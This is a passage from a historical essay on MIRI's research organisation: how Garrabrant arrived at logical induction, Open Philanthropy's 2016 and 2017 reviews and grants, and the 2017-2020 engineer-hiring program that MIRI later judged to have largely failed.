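Garrabrant soon turned the question into a project for the Los Angeles group. Benford's law is the observation that in many collections of numbers, the first digit is a 1 about 30.1 percent of the time (log₁₀ 2 ≈ 0.301). The powers of 3 provably follow it. In *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty and the Benford Test*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) use a sequence of powers of 3 that grows so fast that people will probably never learn the first digit of even the third one. An algorithm passes the Benford test if, within a time limit, its probability for "the first digit of the *n*th number is a 1" approaches log₁₀ 2 as *n* grows.

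A programmer could cheat by writing 0.301 into the code. The generalized test therefore covers every sequence of statements that looks random to fast programs, however often those statements are true, and the algorithm has to find that frequency itself.

The group thought about the problem for about six months and repeatedly failed. Garrabrant described one failed attempt in *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty*. The attempt borrowed from Solomonoff induction, an ideal method of prediction that considers all computable hypotheses and favors simple ones. He wrote it up only because he found its failure surprising and instructive.

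In March 2015 Garrabrant found an algorithm that passed. Given a statement, it searches for a simple class of similar statements, then for any fast program that can pick out a part of the class where a different fraction of the statements are true. If it finds no such part, it returns the fraction of true statements in the class so far. Garrabrant thought the algorithm was hacky and ugly, and expected writing it up to be a chore. He asked Muehlhauser for a summer job to do it, and became a MIRI contractor.

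MIRI's 2015 announcement of the paper lists six authors, and the conference version adds a seventh, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen. In his history, Garrabrant credits the group with thinking about the problem together, but he does not say what each member contributed, apart from Demski. The others' most likely contribution was helping to rule out bad ideas, which other able mathematicians nearby could probably have done too.

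### Two algorithms with opposite faults

After his first MIRI workshop, in May 2015, Garrabrant noticed that the new algorithm might never settle on a probability for any single statement. Demski's prior did settle, and its final probabilities were coherent, meaning that they obeyed the constraints of logic. But before settling, it gave no sensible odds on a late digit of π. Garrabrant changed the framework slightly to fit both algorithms, and set out to find one that would settle on coherent probabilities and give sensible odds in the meantime.

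At MIRI's summer fellows program in July he defined an intermediate goal, inductive coherence. Coherence in the limit is a weak requirement, because an algorithm can meet it while giving arbitrary answers about a long computation until it has run that computation. *Inductive Coherence* (Garrabrant, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2016) sets stronger requirements. If a fast program can list triples of statements with exactly one true statement in each, the sum of the three probabilities must approach one as the list goes on, even if the proofs become enormously long. The probability of a contradiction must approach zero, and the probabilities must converge along any quickly computable list in which each statement implies the next.

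Garrabrant had no algorithm that did this, but a couple of months later Fallenstein showed that a modified form of Demski's prior was enough. By then the problem was precise, and another good logician could have solved it after learning the background. Fallenstein already knew the background and could work on the proof while Garrabrant worked on something else.

It is hard to say how much inductive coherence contributed. Logical induction implies it, and Garrabrant had hoped it would bring the two requirements closer together. But by his account, the idea that eventually united them concerned the Benford test and ordinary coherence in the limit. Inductive coherence may have helped only indirectly, by keeping him thinking about the right problem.

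By November 2015 he had a cleaner algorithm for the Benford test. It used "sleeping experts", predictors that may each abstain on some days. He also noticed that reflective oracles, which Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano had developed, would let each predictor consult the overall average and defer to it. He started full-time at MIRI in December and devised a stronger version of the test, which his own algorithm failed. In January 2016 he found an algorithm that passed it, using a lemma that Jessica Taylor had proved for a separate project.

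The lemma is a result in online learning theory, and one of that field's many specialists outside alignment could plausibly have proved it. But a specialist would first have needed to know that somebody wanted it. Taylor worked at the same small institute and did not need to be thinking about logical uncertainty to prove it.

### February 2016

While walking to work in February 2016, Garrabrant noticed that one condition would make the probabilities both pass the Benford test and become coherent. The condition is that no gambler can win without limit if he starts with a finite amount of money, sees the probabilities each day and bets whenever he likes. The trader who sells digits at 30 cents shows why such probabilities must pass the Benford test. They must also become coherent, because if the prices of a statement and its negation settled at 40 and 50 cents, a gambler could buy both for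 90 cents, collect $1 whichever was true, and do it again every day.

Garrabrant told Demski and everyone at the MIRI office. Taylor was the first to suggest making the gamblers continuous, as one does with reflective oracles. The same day, Taylor and Garrabrant showed that there are always prices that no continuous gambler can exploit, and that continuous gamblers are enough to guarantee both properties. Garrabrant thinks the main work on logical induction was done at that point.

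Taylor, who had joined the staff only in the second half of 2015, clearly sped up the work here. But Fallenstein and Christiano knew reflective oracles equally well, and participants in the November 2012 workshop had used a similar device, giving a system access to its own probabilities only to within a small margin. Statisticians had a precursor called defensive forecasting, in which a forecaster chooses probabilities that a known betting strategy cannot beat. Someone with any of these backgrounds could plausibly have supplied the argument in days or weeks. A mathematician new to the subject might have needed much longer, because the gambling picture does not make it obvious that self-reference will cause trouble.

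Garrabrant's own insight also had precedents. Bruno de Finetti argued in 1937 that a bookmaker can use a set of bets, called a Dutch book, to take money without risk from anyone whose beliefs break the rules of probability. The philosophers Ian Hacking, in 1967, and Ellery Eells, in 1990, wanted a weaker version for people who do not know all of logic. Scott Aaronson, a complexity theorist, argued in 2013 that computational limits must play a part in any answer. Three computer scientists had already designed a learning algorithm as a betting market in 2012. When a reader asked Garrabrant how much the Dutch-book theorems had suggested the market idea, another reader guessed that they were between "very" and "crucially" important.

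Most of the ingredients had been public for years before anyone combined them. Unlike other readers of that literature, Garrabrant had spent about ten months trying to meet two precise requirements at once. An additional researcher who had read Hacking and Eells would not necessarily have seen how to use their work. But hardly anyone else was trying, so the long delay does not prove that the step needed extraordinary talent.

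Garrabrant and his colleagues then spent six months cleaning up the theory, still unsure whether to publish it. The first version already had basically all the properties in the final paper. In *Stuff That's Happened*, Aaronson (2016) called it a major paper and gave its length as 130 pages. The paper proves a long list of theorems, many of them by designing a trader who would profit if the theorem were false.

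Several mathematicians can work on such proofs at once, so additional hires would most obviously have saved time at this stage. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen, Critch, Soares and Taylor wrote the paper. They thanked thirteen others by name, along with the summer fellows and three MIRIx groups. In his history, Garrabrant does not specify which of the five did what during the last six months, so readers cannot tell from it whether Benson-Tilsen, Critch or Soares contributed anything that another careful mathematician could not have.

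### What had to wait for what

| Step | When | What it had to wait for |
|---|---|---|
| Benford test | Late 2014 | The question about late digits of π |
| First algorithm to pass it | March 2015 | The test, and about six months of failed attempts |
| Goal of meeting both requirements | Mid-2015 | That algorithm and Demski's prior, in one framework |
| One condition that covers both | February 2016 | The joint goal |
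| Proof that suitable prices exist | The same day | The condition and the continuity argument |
| Full theory and paper | September 2016 | The proof |

Other people contributed from outside this chain. Demski had finished his prior before the chain began, and Taylor's lemma and reflective oracles came out of separate research. Fallenstein's proof needed Garrabrant's definition of inductive coherence, but Garrabrant did not have to wait for the proof. Colleagues thus helped most through work they had already done, which Garrabrant could use because he talked to them.

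The proof came about 18 months after the conversation about digits. The first part of that time was spent looking for any algorithm that would pass the Benford test. People can do that search independently, so two or three more groups like the one in Los Angeles might have found one sooner. It is less clear how anyone could have divided the next ten months of work, because the main difficulty was seeing that two requirements were really one. A second person could have worked on the same problem but could not have taken on half of it.

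MIRI probably helped most by giving Garrabrant time. He worked on the Benford test while at UCLA, became a MIRI contractor in 2015 and went full-time that December. The insight behind logical induction came about two months later. The timing fits the serial model, though it may be a coincidence.

### Evidence from one success

Garrabrant wrote his account afterward and admits he cannot remember exactly which parts of his first proposal he had by June 2013. Other documents support much of his chronology. The Benford paper was out by September 2015, and its conference version calls combining its approach with coherence in the limit an important next step. In slides for a talk on August 6, 2016, Critch used the names "Garrabrant inductors" and "Garrabrant induction criterion", so at least one co-author agreed that Garrabrant deserved the main credit.

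The published papers do not confirm the date of the insight, though. *Inductive Coherence*, which appeared in April 2016, still described how to reconcile its framework with the Benford work as unclear, although by Garrabrant's dates he and Taylor had done this two months earlier. The passage was probably written before February, or the group may have left it alone because they had not decided whether to publish logical induction. Someone who followed only MIRI's papers that spring would have thought the main problem unsolved.

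Discoverers also tend to remember their own steps. Garrabrant generously credits Demski's corrections and Taylor's continuity argument, but he could easily have forgotten a conversation that only steered him away from a bad idea. Members of the Los Angeles group might rate their own contributions higher than he does in his history.

The larger difficulty is that logical induction succeeded, and nobody has written a comparable month-by-month history of a problem on which MIRI's researchers spent the same years and made no progress. Small groups, long conversations and a lucky meeting may have preceded those failures too. A handful of people were enough for this result, but twice as many might have reached it in half the time. The lucky meeting is even some reason to want more people in the field as a whole. Neither Garrabrant nor Demski was on MIRI's staff when they met, and two people who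 share an unusual problem are more likely to meet if more people work on it.

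## The 2016 outside review of MIRI's output and its plan to grow

While Garrabrant and his colleagues were writing up logical induction, Open Philanthropy was considering giving MIRI $1.5 million a year for two years. Open Philanthropy was a joint project of the foundation Good Ventures and the charity evaluator GiveWell. The grant would have closed much of MIRI's funding gap and let it hire four to six more full-time researchers. To help it decide, Open Philanthropy asked outsiders to judge what MIRI's newer people had produced.

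MIRI had seven researchers on staff in the autumn of 2016 and wanted 13 to 17. Soares told Open Philanthropy that $3 million to $4 million a year, up from about $2 million, would pay for nine core researchers, four to eight supporting ones, and the staff to run the institute. If MIRI reached the larger budget and had two years of reserves, Soares would put no more time into fundraising. Any money beyond that would go into prizes for open technical questions, for which MIRI wanted $5 million. Beyond about 17 people, then, he preferred paying outsiders for results to hiring more staff.

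### Five results and their reviewers

MIRI sent Open Philanthropy five results from the previous 18 months that it considered particularly noteworthy. Open Philanthropy had asked it to favor work by newer staff, because it wanted to know whether one more hire would contribute anything valuable. It also wanted to avoid older work that MIRI had done with Paul Christiano, who was by then one of Open Philanthropy's technical advisers.

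Four of the results concerned logical uncertainty: *Inductive Coherence*; a paper on learning from delayed feedback; *Optimal Predictors*, an unfinished draft by Vadim Kosoy; and logical induction, which was still confidential. The fifth was software that Benja Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar had built to let a proof-checking system reason about its own proofs.

Open Philanthropy had four technical advisers, the AI researchers Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei. Two of them read each of the four written papers. Open Philanthropy also recruited seven computer science professors and one graduate student as anonymous reviewers. Only Christiano and Daniel Dewey, Open Philanthropy's program officer for AI risk, reviewed logical induction, after MIRI presented it to them in person. Dewey also spent about 100 hours trying to understand how MIRI's agenda was supposed to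 make advanced AI safer. At the end, the advisers and grant-makers met for a day to compare impressions.

### Nontrivial but unimpressive

Most of the reviewers considered the work technically nontrivial but unimpressive. The clear exception was the paper by Fallenstein and Kumar, which deals with the Löbian obstacle. A proof system can partly avoid this obstacle by proving the soundness of only a slightly weaker version of itself. The paper's software automates such reasoning for as many successive versions as the user likes, although each additional version requires a stronger assumption about very large sets. In Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI’s Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016), an outside reviewer called this an important milestone and estimated that only about 20 people in the world could have started such a project immediately.

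The delayed-feedback paper did much worse. It is about how to combine the advice of several forecasters when the results take longer and longer to arrive. Suppose outcomes come in ever longer runs, each decided by one coin toss. After a long run of heads, a standard method gives almost all the weight to the forecaster who always predicts heads, though the next toss is just as likely to be tails. MIRI's algorithm avoids this mistake if one of its forecasters always gives the best possible odds. One outside reviewer thought an expert could reproduce the results in a couple of weeks and write them up correctly in a month or two. The other thought a competent graduate student would need a day or two.

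The outside reviewers of *Inductive Coherence* did not find its results very important either. One saw no reason to think that the paper studied the right properties, and pointed out that the algorithm's running time grew doubly exponentially. An adviser found the paper better written than most conference submissions, but doubted that it would help anyone understand a real system with limited computing time.

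Open Philanthropy asked its advisers how much work all this represented. They compared it to what an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. They thought a supervised student would have been substantially more productive.

The reviews of the delayed-feedback paper suggest how a supervisor could have helped. An outside reviewer listed nine earlier works on delayed feedback, some of which the paper had missed. The reviewer also found gaps in the main proof and thought an existing framework would have worked better than the new one. An adviser thought the proof was too complicated, and couldn't tell whether its authors had a reason for this or just didn't know the literature. A specialist could have pointed out much of this in a meeting or two. The paper that reviewers admired had such a specialist, Kumar, who was a major contributor to the proof-checking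 system it used.

If the advisers were right, four to six more people without a supervisor would have repeated the same mistakes, while one experienced researcher might have improved everyone's work. When someone asked in October 2016 whether MIRI would consider hiring a senior mathematician as a supervisor, its staff answered that they had considered it and decided against it because they did not think supervision was a key bottleneck. They were looking for people who could turn informal problems into mathematics. An expert in online learning would have improved a paper on that subject, but might not have known which question about reasoning MIRI should study next.

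### The $500,000 decision

Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 for one year. Open Philanthropy thought it could have justified any figure from nothing to $1.5 million a year, and chose the one that best signaled its attitude. It judged that MIRI had made limited progress and, more tentatively, that the agenda had little potential to reduce risks from AI compared with other research it might fund. The decision therefore doesn't show that a larger team would get less done per person. The advisers might have backed the same hires, at the same productivity, if they had thought the agenda more useful.

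Open Philanthropy gave MIRI a grant partly because it doubted its own assessment of the work. Hardly anyone was clearly qualified to judge it, and Christiano, who had thought about these topics longest, tended to be the most optimistic of the advisers. Open Philanthropy also credited MIRI with drawing attention to the alignment problem early on, and hoped the grant would bring more technical people into the field. MIRI's autumn fundraiser then fell about $160,000 short of its $750,000 target, but later donations made up the difference by late December.

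### What MIRI had predicted

Before the reviews began, Soares wrote down how likely he thought outside reviewers were to find each paper good, bad or "meh". He published the forecasts afterward in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project’s Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent MIRI Papers* (Soares, 2016), warning that he had not thought hard about the numbers.

| Paper | Good | Meh | Bad | What happened |
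|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Inductive Coherence* | 20% | 60% | 20% | Neither outside reviewer was much impressed |
| Delayed feedback | 8% | 57% | 35% | Neither outside reviewer saw much significance in it |
| *Optimal Predictors* | 25% | 35% | 40% | Very mixed reviews |
| Fallenstein and Kumar | 10% | 65% | 25% | The one outside reviewer praised it highly |

Soares correctly predicted the general reception but not which paper would do best. MIRI had also warned that reviewers would probably be unimpressed whether or not it had made substantial progress, because they would not have time for enough conversation. If so, the bad reviews are weak evidence against MIRI. But the praise for Fallenstein and Kumar weakens this defense, because it shows that an outsider could read a MIRI paper on an obscure subject and recognize its quality.

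MIRI (2016) accepted that the reviews were generally negative and called most of the criticism reasonable, but replied that the results in the two criticized papers had "led directly" to logical induction. Soares was more careful, saying that he found neither paper compelling alone. He was interested in the incompatibility between their simple methods, one for respecting logic and the other for learning from patterns. Logical induction resolved that conflict.

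*Inductive Coherence* has a smaller part in Garrabrant's own account, so "directly" is probably too strong. But the conflict was real, and one of the advisers suggested, in an otherwise discouraging review, that MIRI's difficulty in reconciling its two notions of good reasoning might be more interesting than the paper.

Soares later said MIRI's researchers had finished the proof for the delayed-feedback paper in less than a week, which fits the reviewers' estimates well. He disagreed with them about where the difficulty lay, and thought the impressive part was that Garrabrant had noticed the conflict at all. Yudkowsky went further in an email that Soares published with his reply. He expected the ideas that eventually matter for safe AI to be simple enough at their core to state in three paragraphs, and he regarded a hard-looking proof as a sign that MIRI was still confused. He may be right,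 but a group that holds this view can dismiss almost any complaint that its results look easy.

### Was the comparison fair?

Outsiders argued about the verdict that autumn and winter. One academic, who decided to donate to MIRI for the first time, called the graduate-student comparison "bemusingly unfair". He knew mathematics doctoral students at Oxford and thought MIRI's output might match that of some of the most talented ones. He thought the reviewers had given too little credit for stating the problems precisely, since the solutions are sometimes easy once that is done. He also thought that quick progress is much easier in an established field than in a new one. He agreed, however, that supervision might have made the papers clearer.

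Steinhardt replied that the reviewers had cared about more than difficult proofs. Several of their objections were to the definitions, such as the complaint that *Inductive Coherence* gave no good reason for its choice of properties. The donor accepted this. Objections to definitions are serious for a group whose main product is supposed to be good definitions.

Another commenter found it hard to imagine MIRI getting a fairer hearing, since Dewey and Christiano had both worked with MIRI before and Dewey had spent 100 hours on the question. He thought the simplest explanation was that MIRI was not doing much good research, and that if it could not convince Dewey, it had little hope of convincing the wider AI field. He still considered the graduate-student comparison harsh, because of how Open Philanthropy had selected the papers.

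Soares took much of the blame for the failure to convince Dewey. Midway through the process, Dewey wrote a summary of what he had learned, which showed that Soares had failed to convey many ideas he thought he had explained. Dewey had already done alignment research at FHI, so if he could misunderstand so much, new researchers would probably also take up a lot of their colleagues' time. MIRI's insistence on a close fit in research taste may have been one way to reduce that time.

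### The next hire

Open Philanthropy chose work by newer staff to learn what an additional researcher might contribute, but three of the five results it reviewed came mainly from Garrabrant. He was the lead author of *Inductive Coherence*, the delayed-feedback paper and logical induction, and had done some of this work before he joined the staff. Open Philanthropy did not review a comparable set of papers by MIRI's longer-serving researchers, so it could not show whether the newcomers were less productive or whether outsiders would have found everybody's work equally unimpressive.

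The advisers' estimate of one to three years of a student's work covered only the results MIRI had sent, so it also can't be used to measure the return on the roughly seven researcher-years MIRI paid for in those 18 months. By Soares's count, MIRI released ten papers on its research agendas between January 2015 and March 2016. He had also suggested reviewing the solution to the grain of truth problem, which he gave at least a 40 percent chance of impressing outsiders, but Open Philanthropy did not include it.

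Logical induction is the bigger problem for any such estimate. It may be worth more than the other four results together, and Open Philanthropy expected to remain quite uncertain about it until MIRI wrote it up. When results vary this much in value, a review done a few months too early can miss most of that value. A donor who used the review to predict the output of four more hires would have been relying on the work of about one researcher, before anyone could properly assess the best of it.

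### A second agenda with one specialist

MIRI was also trying to broaden its research. Around March 2016, Jessica Taylor came to think that AI safety researchers should spend more time on machine learning. In May, MIRI announced that it would divide its time between agent foundations and a new agenda, Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems, which Taylor led. The agenda started from the question of what researchers should work on if they knew that human-level AI would arrive in about 20 years and resemble the deep learning of 2016.

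The new agenda lists eight theoretical problems, according to Taylor's later post *Why I am not currently working on the AAMLS agenda*. Open Philanthropy thought it might rate this work more highly than agent foundations, but worried that MIRI would have less of an advantage over other groups in this area. Taylor was the only MIRI staff member with much hands-on experience of machine learning. MIRI hoped to hire more people for the agenda and had run a second workshop on machine learning by the end of 2016.

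Taylor then stopped working on the agenda, as the post's title indicates. In 2018 a MIRI employee said that the institute's researchers still returned to the agenda's problems occasionally, but mostly had not found them tractable enough to focus on. *2018 AI Safety Literature Review and Charity* (2018), an outside assessment for donors, found that most of MIRI's published work was still on agent foundations. The reviewer had considered the turn toward machine learning a mistake and was relieved that so little had changed. The assessment also argued that few people outside MIRI, even among those worried about AI, would have produced this work. If so, an extra researcher at MIRI was less likely to duplicate others' work.

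### The 2017 grant

In 2017 Dewey published his own view of agent foundations. He was ambivalent about funding more of it, and thought MIRI was already about the right size to find out whether the approach was useful. Later that year Open Philanthropy nevertheless gave MIRI $3.75 million over three years, or $1.25 million a year, two and a half times the rate of the first grant. The total was larger than the $3 million over two years that it had decided against in 2016.

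The main reason was a very positive review of logical induction by one machine-learning researcher. Open Philanthropy did not name the reviewer, but described them as having an outstanding reputation in the field and an interest in AI safety. It had not previously found anyone with comparable credentials who was as excited about MIRI's technical work. By then it had also made several other AI safety grants, so it worried less that a large grant to MIRI would look like an endorsement of MIRI's approach in particular.

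Open Philanthropy was still skeptical on balance after hearing its advisers' opinions, but it had become more confident that MIRI's research had a "nontrivial chance of turning out to be extremely valuable". A funder can believe this while expecting most of a group's papers to matter little. One critic objected that a single anonymous reviewer was a poor basis for a grant of this size, and that Open Philanthropy would not share the reviewer's reasoning. The commenter who had found the 2016 review so fair had bet $1,000 that Open Philanthropy's next review would not be more favorable. He conceded, and the winner sent the money to MIRI.

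The new grant was meant to cover about half of MIRI's budget, mostly salaries. After its 2016 fundraiser, MIRI was ready to try out several potential hires, but only if it was confident of its funding for the next few years. By the end of 2017 it had the money but was short of suitable people. *MIRI 2017 Fundraiser and Strategy Update* (2017) announced that MIRI could expand the research team quickly if it found them, and was now looking for exceptional software engineers.

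## The 2017 to 2020 program meant to scale with engineers

MIRI wanted engineers because it thought it had found research that more people could speed up. In its December 2017 fundraising post, MIRI (2017) dropped its earlier ceiling of about 17 researchers and set a goal of adding about ten research staff within two years, mostly software engineers. It did not expect to run out of important work for them. It also thought the amount of money it could use well would grow in proportion to the number of researchers it added, which suggests it expected the tenth hire to be about as useful as the first. In the economists' terms, MIRI was assuming a λ close to 1, at least for its next ten hires.

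Nate Soares wrote in his 2018 update that progress on the new work was "more scalable in researcher hours", because excellent engineers from a variety of backgrounds could now contribute, not only an unusual kind of mathematician. Researchers also had clearer hints about what to try next than in agent foundations, so MIRI could relax its requirements on research taste somewhat. It wanted people as capable as a very good Google programmer. They didn't need a doctorate, a background in machine learning or any research experience, but they had to work in Berkeley.

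The 2017 to 2020 program was MIRI's most direct test of adding people. MIRI predicted that a larger team would make faster progress, hired more people, and reported three years later on how the work had gone.

### What the engineers were there to build

The program combined separate ideas from Fallenstein, Yudkowsky and Soares, and Fallenstein had begun a predecessor around 2015. Its most ambitious aim was a new foundation for optimization. Most modern AI systems learn through gradient descent, which adjusts a huge number of internal values a little at a time to reduce errors. Nobody designs the resulting system in detail, and it is hard to find out how it works or what it is aiming at. MIRI hoped for a method that would apply as broadly as gradient descent but produce systems people could understand and direct from the start. The method did not have to be as fast or as easy to use, and Soares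 warned that it would not be able to classify cat pictures any time soon.

MIRI also wanted to find parts of thinking that could be fully transparent without returning to the hand-written rules of early AI. A third theme was experiments on alignment problems deeper than any yet put into software. MIRI kept the technical details private, so the public descriptions are hardly more specific than this.

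The engineers were to write software for testing the researchers' intuitions, and tools for repeating such tests quickly. They wrote much of it in Haskell, a programming language with close ties to mathematical logic, and often thought about their code in terms of type theory. In type theory, every expression has a type, such as "whole number" or "list of names". Before a program runs, a type-checker rejects it if its types don't fit together. In richer versions, a type can represent a theorem, and any program of that type is a proof of the theorem. Soares told potential recruits that they would get clear feedback of the form "did my code type-check?", which conceptual researchers rarely get. But a type-checker can only confirm that a program is consistent with its specification, and MIRI's main difficulty was knowing what to specify.

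Soares still expected the work to be serial, but engineers could shorten each round. If a round takes two weeks of thinking and six of programming, a team that programs three times as fast finishes it in four weeks instead of eight. Even if programming took no time, the round would still take two weeks, because somebody has to work out what the last test meant and what to try next. The case for hiring engineers therefore depended on programming being the slow part.

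### Eight hires against a target of ten

Ben Weinstein-Raun and James Payor had joined the research staff by late November 2018, when MIRI (2018) still considered ten hires by the end of 2019 "doable (though ambitious)". Edward Kmett, a well-known Haskell programmer, followed within days as the third and last hire of 2018. In its review of that year, MIRI (2019) lowered its forecast to between six and eight hires, though it thought nine or ten were still quite possible. MIRI's *December 2019 Newsletter* (2019) then reported five hires for 2019 and a sixth person due to start in February 2020. MIRI had made eight hires in the two years, at the top of its revised forecast. The February hire would bring its research team to 20 people, including one on a six-month trial.

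| Year | MIRI's spending forecast | Actual spending | New research staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | $2.8 million | $3.75 million | 3 |
| 2019 | $3.5 million (made in 2017); $4.4–5.5 million (made in 2018) | About $6 million | 5 |
| 2020 | $6.4–7.4 million | $7.7 million | 1, due in February |

Spending grew much faster than the team. In 2017, MIRI expected that ten hires would bring its 2019 budget to $3.5 million. It made eight hires and spent about 70 percent more than that. The extra money in 2018 went partly to recruiting, including about $170,000 more than planned on internships, and partly to raising some salaries that were well below market rates. MIRI also spent about $300,000 on securing and renovating a larger office. In December 2020, MIRI (2020) estimated that year's spending at slightly above $7.4 million and attributed most of the overrun to moving staff and taking precautions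 during the pandemic. MIRI (2024) gives a final figure of $7.7 million for 2020, the highest for any year from 2019 to 2023.

MIRI spent about $17 million from 2018 to 2020 on all its work, including agent foundations and administration, and has not published the program's share. The headcount also includes people who did not work mainly on the program. Evan Hubinger, one of the 2019 hires, planned to continue his own research on how to keep the goals of a trained AI in line with its training. Kmett described himself as working "around the edges" of MIRI's projects. He helped when one of them came close to his expertise, but some of what he wanted to do needed too much outside feedback to be done in private.

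Buck Shlegeris, a MIRI researcher who also did much of its recruiting, had hoped for even more engineers. In November 2018 he wrote that MIRI would hire dozens if it could, but would more likely hire about ten over the next year. A year later the number was around five. Speaking for himself, he said he now thought MIRI needed to be pickier than he had first believed. The work was so abstract that small differences in competence seemed to lead to large differences in output. MIRI's Haskell code relied on abstractions that helped programmers who understood them and hindered those who had trouble learning them. MIRI also had very little management, so engineers often had to decide for themselves what to work on, which required understanding the whole project.

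If Shlegeris was right, the work was less scalable than MIRI had thought. An engineer who has to understand everything and choose their own tasks needs something close to research taste, and the new program was supposed to require less of that. Shlegeris thought that with more managers, MIRI could perhaps have used engineers who were very good in other ways. MIRI took pride in its flat structure, but a few good managers might have helped the program more than several more engineers.

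### The AI Risk for Computer Scientists workshops

MIRI relied mainly on AI Risk for Computer Scientists (AIRCS) for hires and job trials. AIRCS was a series of free workshops MIRI ran with CFAR from February 2018. Each lasted four and a half days, and the later ones had about 15 participants. Applicants got in only if Shlegeris thought they were probably above MIRI's technical hiring bar. MIRI and CFAR also hoped that some participants would work on AI safety elsewhere, and several did.

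MIRI ran eight AIRCS workshops in 2018 and eight more in 2019. With 15 people at each, a year's workshops would have had 120 places. By MIRI's review of 2018, one participant from that year had joined full-time, four had taken internships, and about ten more had good prospects of joining within a year. Even if all eight people MIRI hired in 2018 and 2019 had come through AIRCS, it would have run two workshops per hire.

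The workshops also took up a lot of staff time. MIRI said that growing the team had taken a large share of its capacity in 2018. Shlegeris split his time about equally between technical work and recruitment or outreach. By early 2020, Kmett had attended eight to ten workshops, or at least 36 days in well under two years, though he went partly to learn how to talk about AI safety with other programmers. MIRI's budget shows only part of the cost because CFAR also supplied staff. Anna Salamon, CFAR's president and a member of MIRI's board, later agreed with an estimate that CFAR had been about 60 percent a hiring ground for MIRI in those years.

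Arthur Milchior, a French logician, described MIRI's hiring process from an applicant's side in *AIRCS Workshop* (2020). He had seen a post by Shlegeris in February 2019 encouraging software engineers in the effective altruism movement to apply. He took an online quiz and had two one-hour calls with a MIRI researcher. In the first call he said he was not convinced that MIRI's work was important, and he expected that to end his application. Instead, MIRI gave him a two-day programming project, which paid more in two hours than a French doctoral student earned in a day, and invited him to a workshop in California before deciding.

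Participants spent much of the workshop learning CFAR's techniques for clearer thinking and "circling", a group exercise in putting one's feelings into words. One of them asked why they were spending so much of four days on this when they had come to talk about AI. Milchior found it awkward when the staff invited him to practice the techniques on a personal problem, because his biggest problem was that he needed a job, and the people helping him might have a say in whether he got one. He also left without knowing what he would do at MIRI if it hired him. A few days later, Shlegeris told him that MIRI did not want to go further for now.

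In the comments on *AIRCS Workshop*, Shlegeris called Milchior a really smart, good programmer who had done well on the project. But Shlegeris had guessed beforehand that Milchior knew too little about AI safety to be a good fit immediately, and said the workshop had confirmed this. He disputed several remarks that Milchior attributed to people there, and regretted the awkwardness. Salamon added that some people came to several workshops over months or years while they learned the field. Another commenter thought the median participant had a much easier time than Milchior.

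Milchior's is only one case, and he was applying for an internship rather than a permanent job, but it fits what Shlegeris had concluded about hiring. A capable programmer could do well on MIRI's test and still need a lot of background before MIRI could use him. Recruits who needed months of preparation could not speed up the research quickly, and the existing researchers were the people best able to prepare them.

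MIRI planned ten workshops for 2020 and about ten more hires by the end of 2021. The pandemic interrupted both plans. An applicant for an engineering job writes in *I applied for a MIRI job in 2020. Here's what happened next* that MIRI promised to contact them once the pandemic no longer prevented it from hiring, but never did. MIRI may no longer have had such a job to offer by then. Salamon explained in 2021 that MIRI had paid for AIRCS to recruit people for particular research programs, and that it had since discontinued those programs.

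### From "steady progress" to "largely failed"

MIRI was reporting disappointing progress well before the pandemic. It described the new work in 2018 as steady and significant but much slower than it would have liked, partly because the programming meant to speed up the research ran into the usual difficulties of developing software.

Soares gave a similar report for MIRI's 2019 fundraiser (MIRI 2019). He said that progress had been slower than expected, but that he felt a little less confused each week. He and his colleagues would stare at a difficulty for hours, then realize they had been thinking about it wrongly. Sometimes they found that one tool, such as the mathematics of orderings, was the right way to think about three problems that had looked unrelated. He had expected more exciting results sooner, and still expected them reasonably soon. MIRI remained optimistic that more staff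 hours would bring faster progress.

These reports contain little that can be measured. Soares compared the work with his own expectations and sense of confusion, not with MIRI's pace when it was smaller, and a smaller team might have been even slower. But MIRI had roughly doubled its research staff because it believed it knew how to turn researchers' time into progress, and by the end of 2019 it couldn't point to a result it found exciting.

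In December 2020 Soares wrote that the project had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main focus. He did not know whether MIRI had carried out the work badly, the problem was too hard, or the underlying theory was wrong.

Each cause would have different implications for hiring. If the theory was wrong, more engineers could not have made it work, though they might have exposed the mistake sooner. If the problem was very hard, a larger team might have got further. If MIRI carried out the work badly, the growth may have contributed, because senior people were recruiting and training newcomers in an organization with few managers. MIRI has published too little about the project for outsiders to tell which cause was responsible. Many people there, including Soares, kept some hope in the theory, so they did not think anyone had refuted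 it.

A lack of money was not the reason. The 2019 fundraiser fell short of its $1 million goal, raising $601,120 according to MIRI's *February 2020 Newsletter* (2020). But Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $4.38 million in 2020, and MIRI felt secure enough to skip its usual winter fundraiser.

Soares's argument for stopping was that alignment researchers were working to a deadline, because somebody would eventually build AI as capable as people whether or not alignment was ready. A project that needs 30 years is of little use if the deadline is in 15, even if its theory is right. If work is going too slowly, he argued, it is better to drop it and look for something with a real chance of being ready in time. The argument makes sense if the deadline is real, but it also means that calling the program a failure partly meant that it was too slow. Soares didn't say whether twice as many engineers would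 have made the work fast enough.

Most of the program also depended on the ideas of three people who had worked together for years. MIRI hired engineers largely to help test those ideas, so most of the effort would fail if the ideas were wrong. When MIRI listed its options in December 2020, the first was to become a home for a more diverse set of approaches.

MIRI partly credited the decision to a change in how its researchers worked. Many of them had moved to more rural areas in March 2020 and spent the year living and working together in small groups. They found that coordination felt faster, and that they ran more of the experiments that could change their minds and changed direction more often. The largest change of direction was giving up the 2017 program as their main focus. The same team seems to have learned faster after changing its routine, though this too rests on the researchers'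 own impressions.

### What happened to the staff

Some of the program's staff left because MIRI was moving away from work that particularly suited them. Others tried to rescue the original ideas or turned to different experiments. Soares and Yudkowsky looked for more promising plans. MIRI kept supporting the program on a smaller scale in 2021 and 2022. MIRI's favorite public results of 2020 were two pieces of mathematical theory from outside the program.

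Kmett became head of software at Groq, a company that makes hardware for running AI models. By October 2021 Shlegeris was chief technology officer of Redwood Research, a new alignment lab in Berkeley with ten staff, according to Shlegeris's post *We're Redwood Research, we do applied alignment research, AMA*. MIRI helped set up a shared office for Redwood and other groups, and often sent engineers there if they did not obviously fit its own, more unusual research. Some of the recruiting therefore benefited the field even though the program failed, but a count of MIRI's results would not include that benefit.

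### A later judgment from inside MIRI

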